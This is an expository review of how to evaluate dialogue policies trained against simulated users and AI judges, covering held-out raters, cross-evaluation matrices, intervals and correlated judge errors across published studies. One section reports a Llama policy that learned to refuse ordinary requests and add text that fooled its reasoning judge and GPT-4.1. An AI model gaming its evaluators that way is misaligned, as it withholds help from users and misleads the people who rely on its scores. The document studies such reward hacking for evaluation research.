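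A second method answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's accuracy reaches a set level. A series of k answers can come out in at most 2ᵏ ways, so the researcher can reach at most 2ᵏ different final models. If the held-out result for any one of them is misleading with probability β, the chance that it is misleading for the chosen model is at most 2ᵏβ. Ten yes-or-no answers therefore multiply the risk by at most 1,024. A score given to one decimal place on a 100-point scale has about a thousand possible values, so a single score can reveal about as much as all ten answers.

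These guarantees depend on having many independent samples. A developer may have thousands of conversations but only three raters, which it did not pick at random. Applying the method to the panel's conversations can limit overfitting to the prompts, but it can't guarantee that a policy tuned to score well with three particular raters will score well with a fourth.

### Why image benchmarks held up

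Repeated use has done less harm to some public benchmarks than this theory might suggest. Researchers had been testing models on the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet set.

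Roth cites that fall as evidence that repeated use had inflated the old scores, but Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test set, the models with the highest scores should have lost much of their lead on the new one. Instead, the order stayed almost the same, and each point of improvement on the old set corresponded to more than one point on the new set. The harder-images explanation fits this pattern better, so the benchmarks still seem to have been a good guide to which model was better, even though the scores did not carry over.

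A small rater panel is less protected against repeated looks than the old image sets, which each contained at least 10,000 images with fixed labels. With only three raters, individual quirks average out far less, and a developer who reads the raters' comments can learn those quirks directly. The image results are a reason to keep a selection panel after one run, but they don't show how many runs it will stay reliable for.

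### Fewer looks and wider intervals

The simplest remedy is to compare fewer checkpoints. In the opening example, testing five instead of 20 lowers the expected excess from 6.5 points to 4.0. Skipping the others often loses little because neighbouring checkpoints are similar, but the run's real peak may fall between two tested checkpoints. A developer can reduce this risk by testing a few widely spaced checkpoints first and then a few more around the best one, but should write down this second step beforehand and count every checkpoint tested.

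Besides following a written selection rule, a developer can limit how much they learn from each look at the held-out scores. Where several runs share a panel, a colleague or a script can hold the scores and report only whether a run passed a set threshold. This gives the developer less to tune towards, but it also slows debugging, because a "fail" doesn't show what went wrong.

Retesting the two or three best checkpoints in new conversations removes the effect of chance in the first conversations, but the scores still reflect the same raters' preferences. Only a new panel, used just for reporting, removes both effects from the published score, and with three raters its estimate is still noisy.

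Published intervals should reflect that noise. If a developer resamples only the conversations, the interval describes how much the score would change with new conversations and the same raters. Roth found that a similar shortcut produces intervals that are much too narrow in cross-validation, which trains and tests a model several times on different parts of the data. The usual 95% intervals from five such tests contained the score on a large separate set only 55% of the time. The formula treats the five results as independent although their training data overlap, and it uses a cutoff from the normal distribution that is too small for five values. The larger cutoff from the t distribution raised coverage to about 70%.

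To account for variation between raters, the developer can average each rater's score changes between two checkpoints and treat those averages as the data. For the unseen raters C, D and E in the earlier invented example, the mean change between steps 400 and 800 was −4.3 points, with a standard error of 1.2. With three values, the t distribution gives a 95% interval from −9.5 to 0.8, which includes zero even though all three raters scored the later checkpoint lower. Six raters with the same mean and spread would give an interval from −6.5 to −2.1.

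## What per-rater results show, and whether people agree

A developer needs each rater's scores separately to calculate an interval like the one for C, D and E. Unlike an average, those scores also show which raters a policy does well with and whether it trained with them. Researchers often arrange the scores in a cross-evaluation matrix, a table with one row per test rater and one column per policy, where each policy trained with a different rater. The diagonal holds the seen scores, which come from testing each policy with the rater it trained with.

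### How to read the matrix

Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *ConvLab-3*, a paper on the toolkit of the same name for building systems that help people with tasks such as booking a flight or finding a restaurant. They trained three policies, each with a different user simulator, and tested every policy with all three. One simulator, ABUS, follows hand-written rules, while TUS and GenTUS learned from recorded conversations. The scores are success rates under a strict definition of success.

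| Test simulator | Trained with ABUS | Trained with TUS | Trained with GenTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABUS | 0.93 (seen) | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| TUS | 0.71 | 0.79 (seen) | 0.86 |
| GenTUS | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 (seen) |

Policies in the same row can be compared fairly because they all face the same simulator. Of the three policies, the ABUS-trained one does best with ABUS and worst with the other two simulators. The GenTUS-trained policy does better with TUS than the TUS-trained policy does.

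Score differences down a column reflect both the policy's quality and the simulators' difficulty. GenTUS is difficult for every policy, and even the policy trained with it scores 26 points lower with GenTUS than with ABUS. The ABUS-trained policy drops 37 points between the same two rows, which would suggest severe overfitting if GenTUS were not a harder simulator. The 11-point difference between the two drops may come from what the policies trained on.

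The best reference is the initial model, before any of the training in question. If the matrix has a column for it, a developer can subtract its score from each trained policy's score in the same row to get a gain, and then calculate

seen–unseen gap = gain with the seen rater − gain with the unseen raters

Leaving the diagonal out of an average causes a less obvious problem, because the policies' averages then cover different sets of raters. In the table above, the GenTUS-trained policy would average 0.875 and the ABUS-trained policy 0.635. They differ by this much partly because the first average omits the hardest simulator and the second omits the easiest. With TUS, the only simulator that neither policy trained with, the difference is 0.15 instead of 0.24. A developer can avoid the problem by averaging gains, or by comparing two policies only on raters that neither trained with.

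### Simulated callers in 2005

Cross-evaluation of this kind goes back to 2005, when developers usually tested a policy with the same simulator they had used to train it. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues asked whether such policies were good in general or only suited to one simulator. They built three statistical models of people booking flights by phone, all from the same 697 recorded conversations. The simplest, Bigram, picks the caller's reply based only on the system's last move. The Levin model adds some of the usual structure of a conversation, and the Pietquin model also gives the caller a goal and a memory.

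They trained one policy with each model for 100,000 rounds. Each policy had to find out the two cities, the date and the time. In the tests, it earned 25 points for obtaining each of these four details and another 25 for confirming it, and lost one point per action.

The policy trained with the Bigram simulator averaged 129.9 points when tested with the same simulator. The best of the four hand-built systems in the recordings averaged 108.2, so the new policy was a clear improvement by the standard test. But its average fell to 62.9 when the Pietquin model simulated the caller. The policies trained with the Levin and Pietquin models, by contrast, did about as well with the Bigram simulator as the Bigram-trained policy did.

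Schatzmann and colleagues then found that, in many situations, the Bigram-trained policy just repeated a detail, as in "So you're leaving from Boston", and waited for more information. The Bigram caller often answered such remarks as if they were questions, but the other two callers usually said nothing, so the policy kept trying and lost a point each time.

All three policies opened the call by asking for all four details at once, a fault the matrix did not expose. On average, the learned policies asked for more than 90% of the missing details in a single turn, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-built systems. A real caller might misunderstand or hang up, but none of the simulators modelled this, so the habit did not hurt the policies' results in any of the nine tests. Zhu and colleagues track how many actions a policy takes per turn because simulators handle an overload of information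 better than people do.

The researchers also ran a check without a simulator, using recorded conversations with real callers. They measured how closely the system's moves in each conversation matched those of a learned policy, and whether closer matches went with higher scores. The correlations were 0.28 for the Pietquin-trained policy, 0.21 for the Levin-trained one and 0.16 for the Bigram-trained one. The Bigram-trained policy again comes last, but the correlations are weak. The evidence is also indirect, because the conversations only partly resemble what each policy would have done.

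### Six restaurant systems tested with people

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, compared unseen simulators with real users. They trained six systems, each with a different simulator, to find restaurants and take reservations. Three of the simulators follow hand-written rules for working through a list of goals, and three learned their behaviour from recorded conversations. The simulators in each group differ in how they produce sentences.

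Every simulator held 200 conversations with every system, and 100 crowd workers also tried each system. The workers reported whether the system had solved their problem, with yes scored as 1, partly as 0.5 and no as 0.

| Simulator used in training | Own simulator | Mean, all six | Mean, five unseen | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences | 0.975 | 0.820 | 0.789 | 0.814 |
| Rules, sentences from real users | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.943 | 0.906 |
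| Rules, generated sentences | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.868 | 0.904 |
| Learned, template sentences | 0.990 | 0.616 | 0.541 | 0.781 |
| Learned, sentences from real users | 0.935 | 0.573 | 0.500 | 0.823 |
| Learned, one network for everything | 0.770 | 0.461 | 0.399 | 0.607 |

The fourth system, which Shi and colleagues call Sys-SLT, had the highest success rate with its own simulator, but people ranked it fifth of six. The system that people found most successful had the fifth-highest score with its own simulator. Across the six systems, the rank correlation with people's reports is about −0.1 for the own-simulator score and 0.8 for the mean over unseen simulators. Six systems are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the human scores are too close to separate. Sys-SLT's lead on the own-simulator score is also uncertain, because the first system scored slightly higher in a second set of 100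 conversations per system, at 0.983 against 0.978.

Removing the diagonal lowers Sys-SLT's average from 0.616 to 0.541 but doesn't change the order of the six systems. The order also stays the same if each pair of systems is compared only on the four simulators that neither trained with. The leak therefore inflated most of the averages without changing which system would be chosen. But these systems' averages differ by up to 47 points, and checkpoints from one run are usually much closer together, so a smaller bias could change their order.

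Even for Sys-SLT, most of the 7.5-point drop in its average comes from removing its own simulator, which was an easy user, rather than from overfitting. The three systems trained with rule-based simulators each scored 0.985 with that simulator, only half a point below Sys-SLT. The second system's average went up because its own simulator was harder than most.

The individual scores are more informative than either average. Sys-SLT succeeded in 97.5% and 84% of conversations with the other two learned simulators, but in only 23% to 36% with the three rule-based ones. Shi and colleagues found that the learned simulators rarely asked whether anything else was on offer, while the rules made the other simulators ask more often. Systems trained with the learned simulators were therefore trained on few such requests.

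A developer who had held out only the other two learned simulators would have missed this weakness. Sys-SLT averaged 0.908 on those two, compared with 0.898 for the system people found most successful, so the developer would have narrowly favoured the wrong system. The rule-based simulators exaggerated the weakness, though. Sys-SLT averaged about 0.30 with them, while people gave it 0.78.

### Five simulators and 283 people

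The most complete recent comparison comes from Suh and colleagues, whose training loop appeared at the start of this account. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with four different user simulators, all built on one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- Basic role-play: the model follows an instruction to act as a user with a given goal.
- Real openings: the first message comes from a real conversation, and the model role-plays the rest.
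- Personas: this adds a randomly chosen style of behaviour, such as impatience or frequent typing errors.
- Fine-tuned: the model trained on what real users wrote in about 270,000 WildChat conversations.

The fifth simulator, kept for testing, was a second fine-tuned model trained on later WildChat conversations, none of which were in the first fine-tuned model's training data. The table shows judge scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with 95% intervals of at most ±0.4.

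| Test simulator | Initial assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 (seen) | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 (seen) | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 (seen) | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 (seen) |
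| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The diagonal scores, from testing each assistant with the simulator it was trained with, are badly misleading here. The assistant trained with basic role-play comes first and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator comes last, but their order is exactly reversed with the second fine-tuned simulator. The more cooperative the simulated user, the higher the diagonal score. Anyone relying on these scores alone would have recommended the worst of the four assistants.

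This matrix includes the initial assistant, so we can calculate the gaps. The assistant trained with basic role-play scores 15.5 points lower with the second fine-tuned simulator than with its own. The initial assistant also scores 7.4 points lower between those rows, so the gap is 8.1 points. The last column of the next table gives the share of checklist items each assistant met on WildBench, the test with real conversations and unseen judges.

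| Assistant | Gain, own simulator | Gain, second fine-tuned simulator | Seen–unseen gap | WildBench items met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | – | – | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play | 20.0 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 53.6% |
| Real openings | 23.5 | 13.6 | 9.9 | 56.6% |
| Personas | 20.7 | 15.7 | 5.0 | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 21.6 | 21.7 | −0.1 | 61.5% |

An assistant with a larger gap can still be the better one. Training with real openings produced a larger gap than basic role-play, but the resulting assistant did better both with the held-out simulator and on WildBench. Developers can use the gap to judge how far to distrust the seen score, but they should compare gains with unseen raters when choosing between policies.

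Averaging over all five simulators would have led to the same choice, since the means are 79.4, 81.9, 83.0 and 85.3 in the order of the table. But the average would have shown a gain of 16.0 points for basic role-play, four more than the gain on the held-out simulator. As in Shi and colleagues' study, including the diagonal scores inflated the result but did not change which method ranked first.

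Lack of practice with vague or uncooperative users seems to explain the 8.1-point gap better than tricks the assistant learned for its own simulator. Such tricks should have given it an advantage in that simulator's row, but it scored 88.5 there, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. An assistant that Suh and colleagues trained on single answers in real conversations, without any simulator, scored 87.8 in the same row. By contrast, the score of Zeng and colleagues' customer-service agent with an unseen customer rose and then fell during training. More demanding simulated users would help in both cases, but stopping earlier helps only if the policy has started to get worse.

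Results by conversation length support this explanation. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it increased its lead over the one trained with real openings as conversations went on. When the role-playing simulator with real openings played the user, the gap between the two assistants hardly changed.

The gap of −0.1 probably makes the fine-tuned simulator look better than it is, because the held-out simulator is more similar to it than to the other three training simulators. The two share a base model, a training method and the website their data came from. However, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also has the highest score in every role-play row, which this similarity can't explain.

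### The judge was not held out

Suh and colleagues changed only the simulator in these tests and kept the training judges. If all four assistants learned to write in a way that these judges overrate, every gain in the table is too high, including the 11.9 points with the held-out simulator.

On WildBench, whose judges were not used in training, the assistant trained with basic role-play met 2.5 percentage points more checklist items than the initial assistant, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 10.4 points more. The basic role-play assistant's gain was thus 24% of the other assistant's on WildBench, compared with 55% in the matrix. We would expect this drop if part of the gain in the matrix came from fitting the training judges' particular preferences. But WildBench also tests only the last answer in a conversation, which may explain part of the drop.

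Suh and colleagues then had 283 people compare three of the assistants. Each participant had a writing task, such as a blog post or a personal statement, and talked to two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn, they picked the better answer and continued from it. The study collected at least 450 choices per pair of assistants, and ties count as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
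|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against initial | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
| Fine-tuned against initial | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Fine-tuned against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

The study found no evidence that people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained model, even though the assistant had gained 20.0 points with its own simulator and 11.9 with a held-out one. The interval includes win rates up to about 55%, which would match the 55.4% on WildBench. But a developer who relied on the held-out simulator would have expected a clear improvement.

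People's comments suggest some of what the scores missed. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with basic role-play, but often found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of context, though some found its responses too long when they wanted something brief.

The study used only writing tasks, which limits how far its result extends. On WildBench, the two trained assistants differed most in creative writing and did not differ clearly in mathematics or coding. The side-by-side design may also have hidden some differences, because after each choice both assistants continued from the preferred answer, so neither had to continue from an answer the rater had rejected. In the simulated tests, each assistant wrote every reply in its conversation.

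### Nine test users, one of which refused

Phan and colleagues used a larger panel, the nine unseen user models described earlier. Both trained agents outperformed the untrained one with every model in the panel. The average scores were 18.5 for the untrained agent, 26.1 for the GPT-5.5-trained agent, and 29.5 for the MIMESIS-trained agent.

These figures combine eight kinds of task, and the results for one, persuasion, look quite different. In this task, the agent argues for or against a statement, and its reward depends on how far the simulated user's opinion moves. Persuasion was one of the five tasks the agents had trained on.

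| Test user | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.8 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.9 | 22.2 | 26.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 13.1 |
| Ditto-8B | 50.4 | 42.5 | 63.5 |
| Osim-8B | 49.6 | 34.9 | 36.1 |
| HumanLM-8B | 46.0 | 38.5 | 46.0 |
| Sotopia-7B | 48.8 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 (refused) | 0 (refused) | 0 (refused) |
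| Mean without Claude Opus 5 | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 |

Training with GPT-5.5 made the agent less persuasive with all eight simulated users it was tested with. The agent may have learned arguments that work mainly on GPT-5.5, or training on five tasks at once may have improved the other four at the expense of persuasion. Scores with GPT-5.5 as the user would help decide between these explanations, but Phan and colleagues report scores only for unseen users, so we can't calculate the gap between seen and unseen users. The MIMESIS-trained agent did about as well as the untrained one on average, but it scored 13 points higher with Ditto-8B and 13 lower with Osim-8B.

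The zeros come from the refusals described earlier. Claude Opus 5 returned nothing on all 672 turns, so the test program treated the user's opinion as unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the role when given the same input. Including the zeros would lower the GPT-5.5-trained agent's mean from 34.6 to 30.8 and the MIMESIS-trained agent's from 43.7 to 38.8. The difference between them would shrink from 9.0 points to 8.0.

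Occasional refusals can distort a comparison more than refusals on every turn, because they are harder to notice and may depend on the policy. Suppose a simulated user refuses whenever an agent argues too aggressively. Scoring each refusal as zero penalises the aggressive agent for the test program's rule, but dropping those conversations removes the agent's worst behaviour from the results. A developer should count refusals separately for each policy and calculate the result both ways.

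### How closely unseen simulators match people

Only two of these five studies, by Shi and colleagues and Suh and colleagues, tested the trained policies with people. In both, the unseen simulators ranked the policies roughly correctly, and more accurately than the simulators the policies were trained with. They were much less reliable about the size of the differences. Shi and colleagues' rule-based simulators made Sys-SLT look far worse than people found it, while Suh and colleagues' held-out simulator showed an 11.9-point improvement that people did not notice.

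Simulated users can also make a task easier or harder than real people do. Phan and colleagues tested one agent, based on GPT-5.5, on the customer-service tasks in τ-bench and changed only the user. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, 82% to 84% with three leading commercial models as the user, and about 48% with two small Qwen models.

An easy simulated user leaves less room for policies to differ, even if such an error is the same for every policy. The four trained assistants in Suh and colleagues' matrix are within 1.1 points of each other when the user is simulated by basic role-play, and 9.8 points apart with the second fine-tuned simulator. Schatzmann and colleagues could not separate their three policies with the Bigram caller, and five of Shi and colleagues' six systems scored between 0.965 and 0.990 with the same easy simulator. Adding raters like these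 to a selection panel does little to improve the choice of policy.

Reading a simulator's conversations is not a reliable way to choose a good simulator. Shi and colleagues had ten volunteers rate simulated conversations. The volunteers gave the highest overall rating, 4.74, to the simulator that had trained Sys-SLT, and 3.74 to the simulator that had trained the system people found most successful. A simulator can write fluent, coherent messages without ever making the requests that cause trouble for a system.

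Suh and colleagues compared their simulators with real users on nine measures. Simulators that were closer to real users in message length and in when they ended the conversation generally trained better assistants. Similarity in average word length or capitalisation did not predict how good the assistants were.

A more informative test is whether an agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people, on both easy and hard tasks. On τ-bench, success rates with MIMESIS differed from those with people by an average of 7 percentage points across difficulty levels, compared with 19 for GPT-5.5. This does not show whether MIMESIS would rank two agents the way people would, and Phan and colleagues have not tested their trained agents with human users.

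A developer can test the panel's ranking directly by having people compare two or three policies, including the initial one, and checking whether their order matches the panel's. This is affordable for a few policies but not for every checkpoint. Suh and colleagues paid each participant $10 and needed about 90 people per pair for an interval of roughly ±4 points. At that rate, comparing fifteen checkpoints with the initial model would take about 1,350 people and cost about $13,500, and the interval would still be too wide to separate neighbouring checkpoints.

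### What a results table should contain

Developers who publish only a mean over raters leave readers unable to do any of these checks. A better table has one row per rater and scores for both the initial and the trained policy. For Suh and colleagues' assistant trained with basic role-play, it would look like this:

| Test | User's side | Judge | Initial | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
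| Basic role-play | seen | seen | 68.5 | 88.5 | 20.0 ± 0.4 |
| Real openings | unseen | seen | 63.3 | 82.9 | 19.6 ± 0.4 |
| Personas | unseen | seen | 63.1 | 79.8 | 16.7 ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned | unseen | seen | 60.9 | 72.9 | 12.0 ± 0.6 |
| Second fine-tuned | unseen | seen | 61.1 | 73.0 | 11.9 ± 0.5 |
| WildBench | real conversations | unseen | 51.1% | 53.6% | 2.5 ± 2.8 points |
| Human study | people | people | – | – | preferred 50.6% of the time (46.5–54.9) |

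The simulator and the judge need separate columns, because a single column marked "held-out" would make four of the five simulated tests look independent of training.

The intervals for the gains are approximate because they treat the initial and trained scores as independent. On WildBench, both assistants answered the same prompts, so a paired comparison would probably give a narrower interval. The gains with unseen simulators range from 11.9 to 19.6, so a mean over those simulators would need the wider interval based on variation between raters.

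A report should list the lowest result from an unseen rater separately, because an average can hide it. The first of Shi and colleagues' systems averaged 0.820 over all six simulators but succeeded in only 54% of conversations with one of them. If the raters differ in strictness, the lowest gain is a better figure to report than the lowest score. The table or an appendix should also give results by type of task, because a mean over tasks can hide a decline in one of them, as it does for persuasion in Phan and colleagues' study.

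Each row should also give the number of conversations and how many failed because the rater refused, returned an unreadable answer or stopped early. If a cell has no valid conversations, the developer should mark it as missing instead of entering a zero.

A table for choosing a checkpoint needs a column for every checkpoint the developer compared, but the matrices in all five studies cover only finished policies.

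## When unseen raters share the training rater's errors

Suppose that training against rater A makes a policy 2 points better and also teaches it a habit that A overrates by 10 points. A records a gain of 12. Raters B and C were not used in training, but they overrate the same habit by half as much, so they each record a gain of 7. The seen–unseen gap is only 5 points, although 10 of A's 12 points are false.

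Let g be the true gain, e the error that the policy has learned to exploit, and β the fraction of that error that the unseen raters share. Then

seen gain = g + e

unseen gain = g + βe

gap = (1 − β)e

A developer can measure the 12 and the 7 but not β, and the true gain depends heavily on it.

| Shared fraction, β | Exploited error, e | True gain, g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
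| 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 12.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 20 | −8 |

Every row fits the same two measurements. If the unseen raters share more than 7/12 of the error, the policy has become worse.

Shared errors can also mislead a selection panel of only unseen raters. If quality falls by 3 points between two checkpoints while the exploited error grows by 10, a panel that shares half of that error (β = 0.5) scores the later checkpoint 2 points higher and selects it.

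Suh and colleagues tested with unfamiliar simulators but kept the training judges, an extreme case of shared errors. β was 1 for anything those judges overrate, so the gap could not reveal the overrating.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much averaging helps when judges make similar mistakes. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

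variance of the panel's mean error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

J independent judges would reduce the variance to σ²/J. The effective panel size is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance as the real panel:

effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Judges, J | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 |

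Five judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as one and a half independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise that equivalent above 1.7.

Shared errors matter more when a program selects for high scores. Afrin and Shihab consider a program that generates K answers and keeps the one a panel of judges scores highest. If the errors are roughly normal, the panel overstates that answer's quality on average by at most √(2v log K), plus any constant offset, where v is the variance of the panel's mean error. Compared with one judge, five independent judges would lower this limit by 55%, but five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 would lower it by only 18%.

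Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 3,000 questions about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges, depending on the dataset. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, they were equivalent to 2.0.

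Some of these questions are ambiguous, which could explain part of the correlation. But even on the 179 items in the main dataset where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective size was only 2.7. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges by the same measure, so people share errors too, but less.

These tests all use questions with fixed options, and the correlation may be different when judges score long conversations. ρ is also not the same as β, because training may lead a policy to exploit an error that only its own rater makes, even if the panel's errors are usually similar, or one of the few errors that an otherwise varied panel shares. A developer will learn more about β by measuring the correlation on the trained policy's answers than on a benchmark.

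### What agreement cannot reveal

It is tempting to trust a score more when the judges agree on it. To see why this can go wrong, suppose each judge's error has two independent parts: c, which all the judges share, and u, which is that judge's own. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement by the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel mean. With constant differences in strictness removed,

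variance of the panel's mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The second formula, which gives the panel's disagreement, does not include the shared error, so a panel can disagree less and still have a less accurate mean. For example, if a panel of five has a shared error with a standard deviation of 4 points and individual errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, its disagreement is 0.8 and its mean is typically off by 4.0 points. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the disagreement rises to 12.8, but the mean is typically off by only 2.0 points.

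More calculation with the same scores can't solve this. Suppose three judges all give one answer 8 points and another 6. They could give these same scores because the first answer is better by two points, or because both deserve a 7 and all three judges overrate the first for its confident tone and underrate the second for its hesitant one.

Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this example. They write a judge's score as the answer's quality plus the judge's constant offset plus an error. If we add any amount h to an answer's quality and subtract h from every judge's error on that answer, no score changes. The value of h can differ between answers, as long as it averages zero. Since the scores stay the same, so do the averages, correlations and disagreements between judges, and we can't use any of these to detect the shared error without outside information or further assumptions.

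Verdicts are still more reliable when the judges agree. On Kohli's main dataset, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. When they were split, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. But if their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

The missing information has to come from another measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. Any noise in the anchor enters every judge's measured error, so the judges look more alike than they are. Using two anchors with independent errors removes this effect, and Afrin and Shihab suggest an exact check and a held-out judge. Using two language models as the anchors may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different families, and the correlation between the judges' rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics problems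 and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where exact checks are hardest to find.

### Simulators that favour their own model

One source of error is self-preference, where a rater scores its own model's answers too highly. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on emotionally difficult conversations, such as comforting an upset user or refusing an angry one. A simulated user updates its mood and its trust in the assistant after each reply, and its final state determines the score, so one model acts as both user and judge. The researchers ran the test with Qwen3-Max as the user, then with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also collected more than 4,000 human judgements on pairs of models. The table shows the ranks of six of the 15 models.

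| Model tested | Qwen3-Max as user | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Each simulator ranked its own model eight places higher than the other simulator did. This kind of error is easy to avoid by never using a model to rate itself or closely related models.

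The last four rows are more worrying, because the two simulators broadly agree with each other and not with people. Without the self-rated models, the rank correlation between the simulators was 0.93, but their correlations with the human ranking were only 0.82 and 0.70. Noise in the human ranking may account for some of the difference, but the conversations also suggest that both simulators gave less weight than people did to two of the models' habits. People seemed to respond well when Gemini treated a problem as one to solve together, and several found it unnatural when Kimi included its private thoughts in a reply.

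Zhu, Huang and colleagues also trained two smaller Qwen models with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 44.8 points with Qwen3-Max and 40.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also improved on two outside benchmarks with other raters, so much of the gain is probably real. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 25.3 points with Qwen3-Max but only 13.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It outscored all 15 existing models with Qwen3-Max, but would have ranked eighth with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The human comparison covered only the 15 existing models, so we don't know how much of either gain people would notice.

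### A training judge that learned from the test judge

A judge may also favour a policy that learned from a model in the judge's family, for example by training on examples that model wrote. This is called preference leakage. It can occur even if the policy and the judge come from different companies, so checking that their names differ does not rule it out.

A related problem can arise when the training judge learned from the test judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a "gold" judge that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Some of these small judges gave a score directly, while others learned to reason first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies against the small judges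 for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the checkpoints on 1,000 new prompts.

Policies trained with judges that gave immediate scores overfit in the ordinary way. Most eventually received the maximum score from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge peaked and then fell sharply. Larger training judges only delayed the fall. The gold judge's scores revealed the overfitting even though the training judges had learned from those scores.

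With the reasoning judges, the gold score also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read more than 100 answers from a Llama policy trained this way and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that led the judge to accept the refusals as correct. Changing the gold judge's instructions to target this behaviour did not stop it from making this error. A developer looking only at the scores would have seen an excellent run with a small gap.

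The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge with no role in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in 89.6% of comparisons, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Policies built on two Qwen models did not do as well on that part of the benchmark. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have made the same mistake.

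Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have been important. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained another 4-billion-parameter judge to reason without showing it the gold judge's reasoning. It agreed with the gold judge almost as well as the imitating judge did (85.1 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies trained with it did not reach high gold scores. One explanation is that the judge that imitated the reasoning also copied weaknesses from the gold judge, which a policy could learn to exploit in both.

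If the gold judge had been used to select checkpoints, it would have favoured the late ones, even though reading a handful of their answers would have been enough to reject them.

### One rubric for every judge

Judges from different families can share an error because a developer gave them the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the policy they had trained on medical questions using their strong verifier. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared its answers with the starting model's, both with and without the training rubrics. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

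The second comparison also produced scores from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

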